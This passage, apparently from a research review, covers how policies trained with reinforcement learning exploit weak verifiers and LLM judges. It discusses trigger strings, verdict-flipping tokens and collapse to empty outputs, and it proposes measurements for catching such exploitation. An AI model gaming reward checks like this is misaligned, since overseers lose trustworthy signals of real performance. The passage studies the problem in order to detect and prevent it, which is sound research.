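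Chance may also have contributed. One of the three policies that Lyu and colleagues had taught to write such tricks did exploit the untrained model on hard questions. So the probe correctly showed that the weakness exists, but it did not measure how likely a policy was to find it. Huang and colleagues' explanation may be partly right in the sense that their policy lacked the habit of writing the trigger, which depends more on its earlier training than on its ability.

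Good results on probes are no more conclusive, as Qwen2.5-72B's low score on Huang and colleagues' 13 fakes shows. Gupta and Joshi also cite a process reward model that withstood gradient-based attacks, which use the model's own parameters to search for text that raises its score. A policy trained against it with reinforcement learning still exploited it.

Searching harder for weaknesses creates the opposite problem, because it can break nearly every judge. That is useful for producing training examples but does not help a developer choose between judges. Li and colleagues searched each judge's own output probabilities for tokens that would flip its verdict. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, these tokens raised the false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Tokens that might realistically appear at the end of a response produced rates of 27.5% to 58%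 on judges based on Llama and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

### Measurements that would predict better

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues' results support measuring early. In medicine, the exploitation rate with the weak verifier was already 39% at the first checkpoint, after 25 steps, which was higher than it ever reached with the strong verifier. Yet the policy's score on the separate HealthBench test did not peak until step 200.

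Measuring only at the start and end of training can be too late, since Li and colleagues' collapsing policies had mostly locked onto empty outputs within about 170 steps. A person can check in between by reading a random sample of accepted responses. This is more efficient than grading a random sample of all responses, because an exploit has to be among the accepted ones. If 5% of accepted responses contain a trigger, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. If only 1% contain it, the chance is 63%.

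A developer could measure how often the verifier accepts each trigger and weight that rate by how often the policy writes the trigger. To find triggers, the developer could sample many thousands of responses from the untrained policy, pick out wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and submit each as the answer to hundreds of other questions. Any that keep passing are triggers. The brace example is a reason to record the acceptance rate for each string separately. Egashira and colleagues' planted phrases and Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run are reasons to record how often the policy writes each string. This method will miss triggers too rare to appear in the sample.

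Two findings support reporting a verifier's false-positive rate on questions that the policy rarely solves. Lyu and colleagues' policies exploited their judges only on hard questions, and Arunkumar and colleagues found optimistic verifiers more damaging than pessimistic ones. A theoretical analysis that Gupta and Joshi cite also supports measuring very low false-positive rates. It concerns a different use of verifiers, picking the best of many answers from a finished model, and finds that the verifier's behaviour near zero false positives limits the accuracy of the chosen answers.

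**The self-internalization gap.** Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge during training. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and compare how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{cond}}(o)\right]$$

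Here $\ell_{\text{cond}}(o)$ is the average log-probability per token of response $o$ when the policy has the rubric, and $\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o)$ is the same quantity when it has only the question. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric. In the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so with the weak verifier it did not show that the policy had stopped improving.

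This signal may not work for the collapses in answer checking, because a policy that writes "Thought Process:" whatever its instructions would assign that phrase the same probability with and without the rubric. The gap would then be close to zero, its best possible value. Nobody has reported testing the signal on such a run, or with a reference answer in place of the rubric.

Lyu and colleagues teach the policy known tricks and then train it against the judge, which is closer to the real situation than any fixed test. Each of their runs produced only about as many responses as Huang and colleagues generated in nine steps, yet the runs ranked the two 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers in the same order as Huang and colleagues' three-day runs. The fake-answer probe also ranked the fine-tuned verifier as the easier to fool, though less clearly. Lyu and colleagues' method still tests only the tricks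 that the developer thought to teach and any others the policy finds in a short time.
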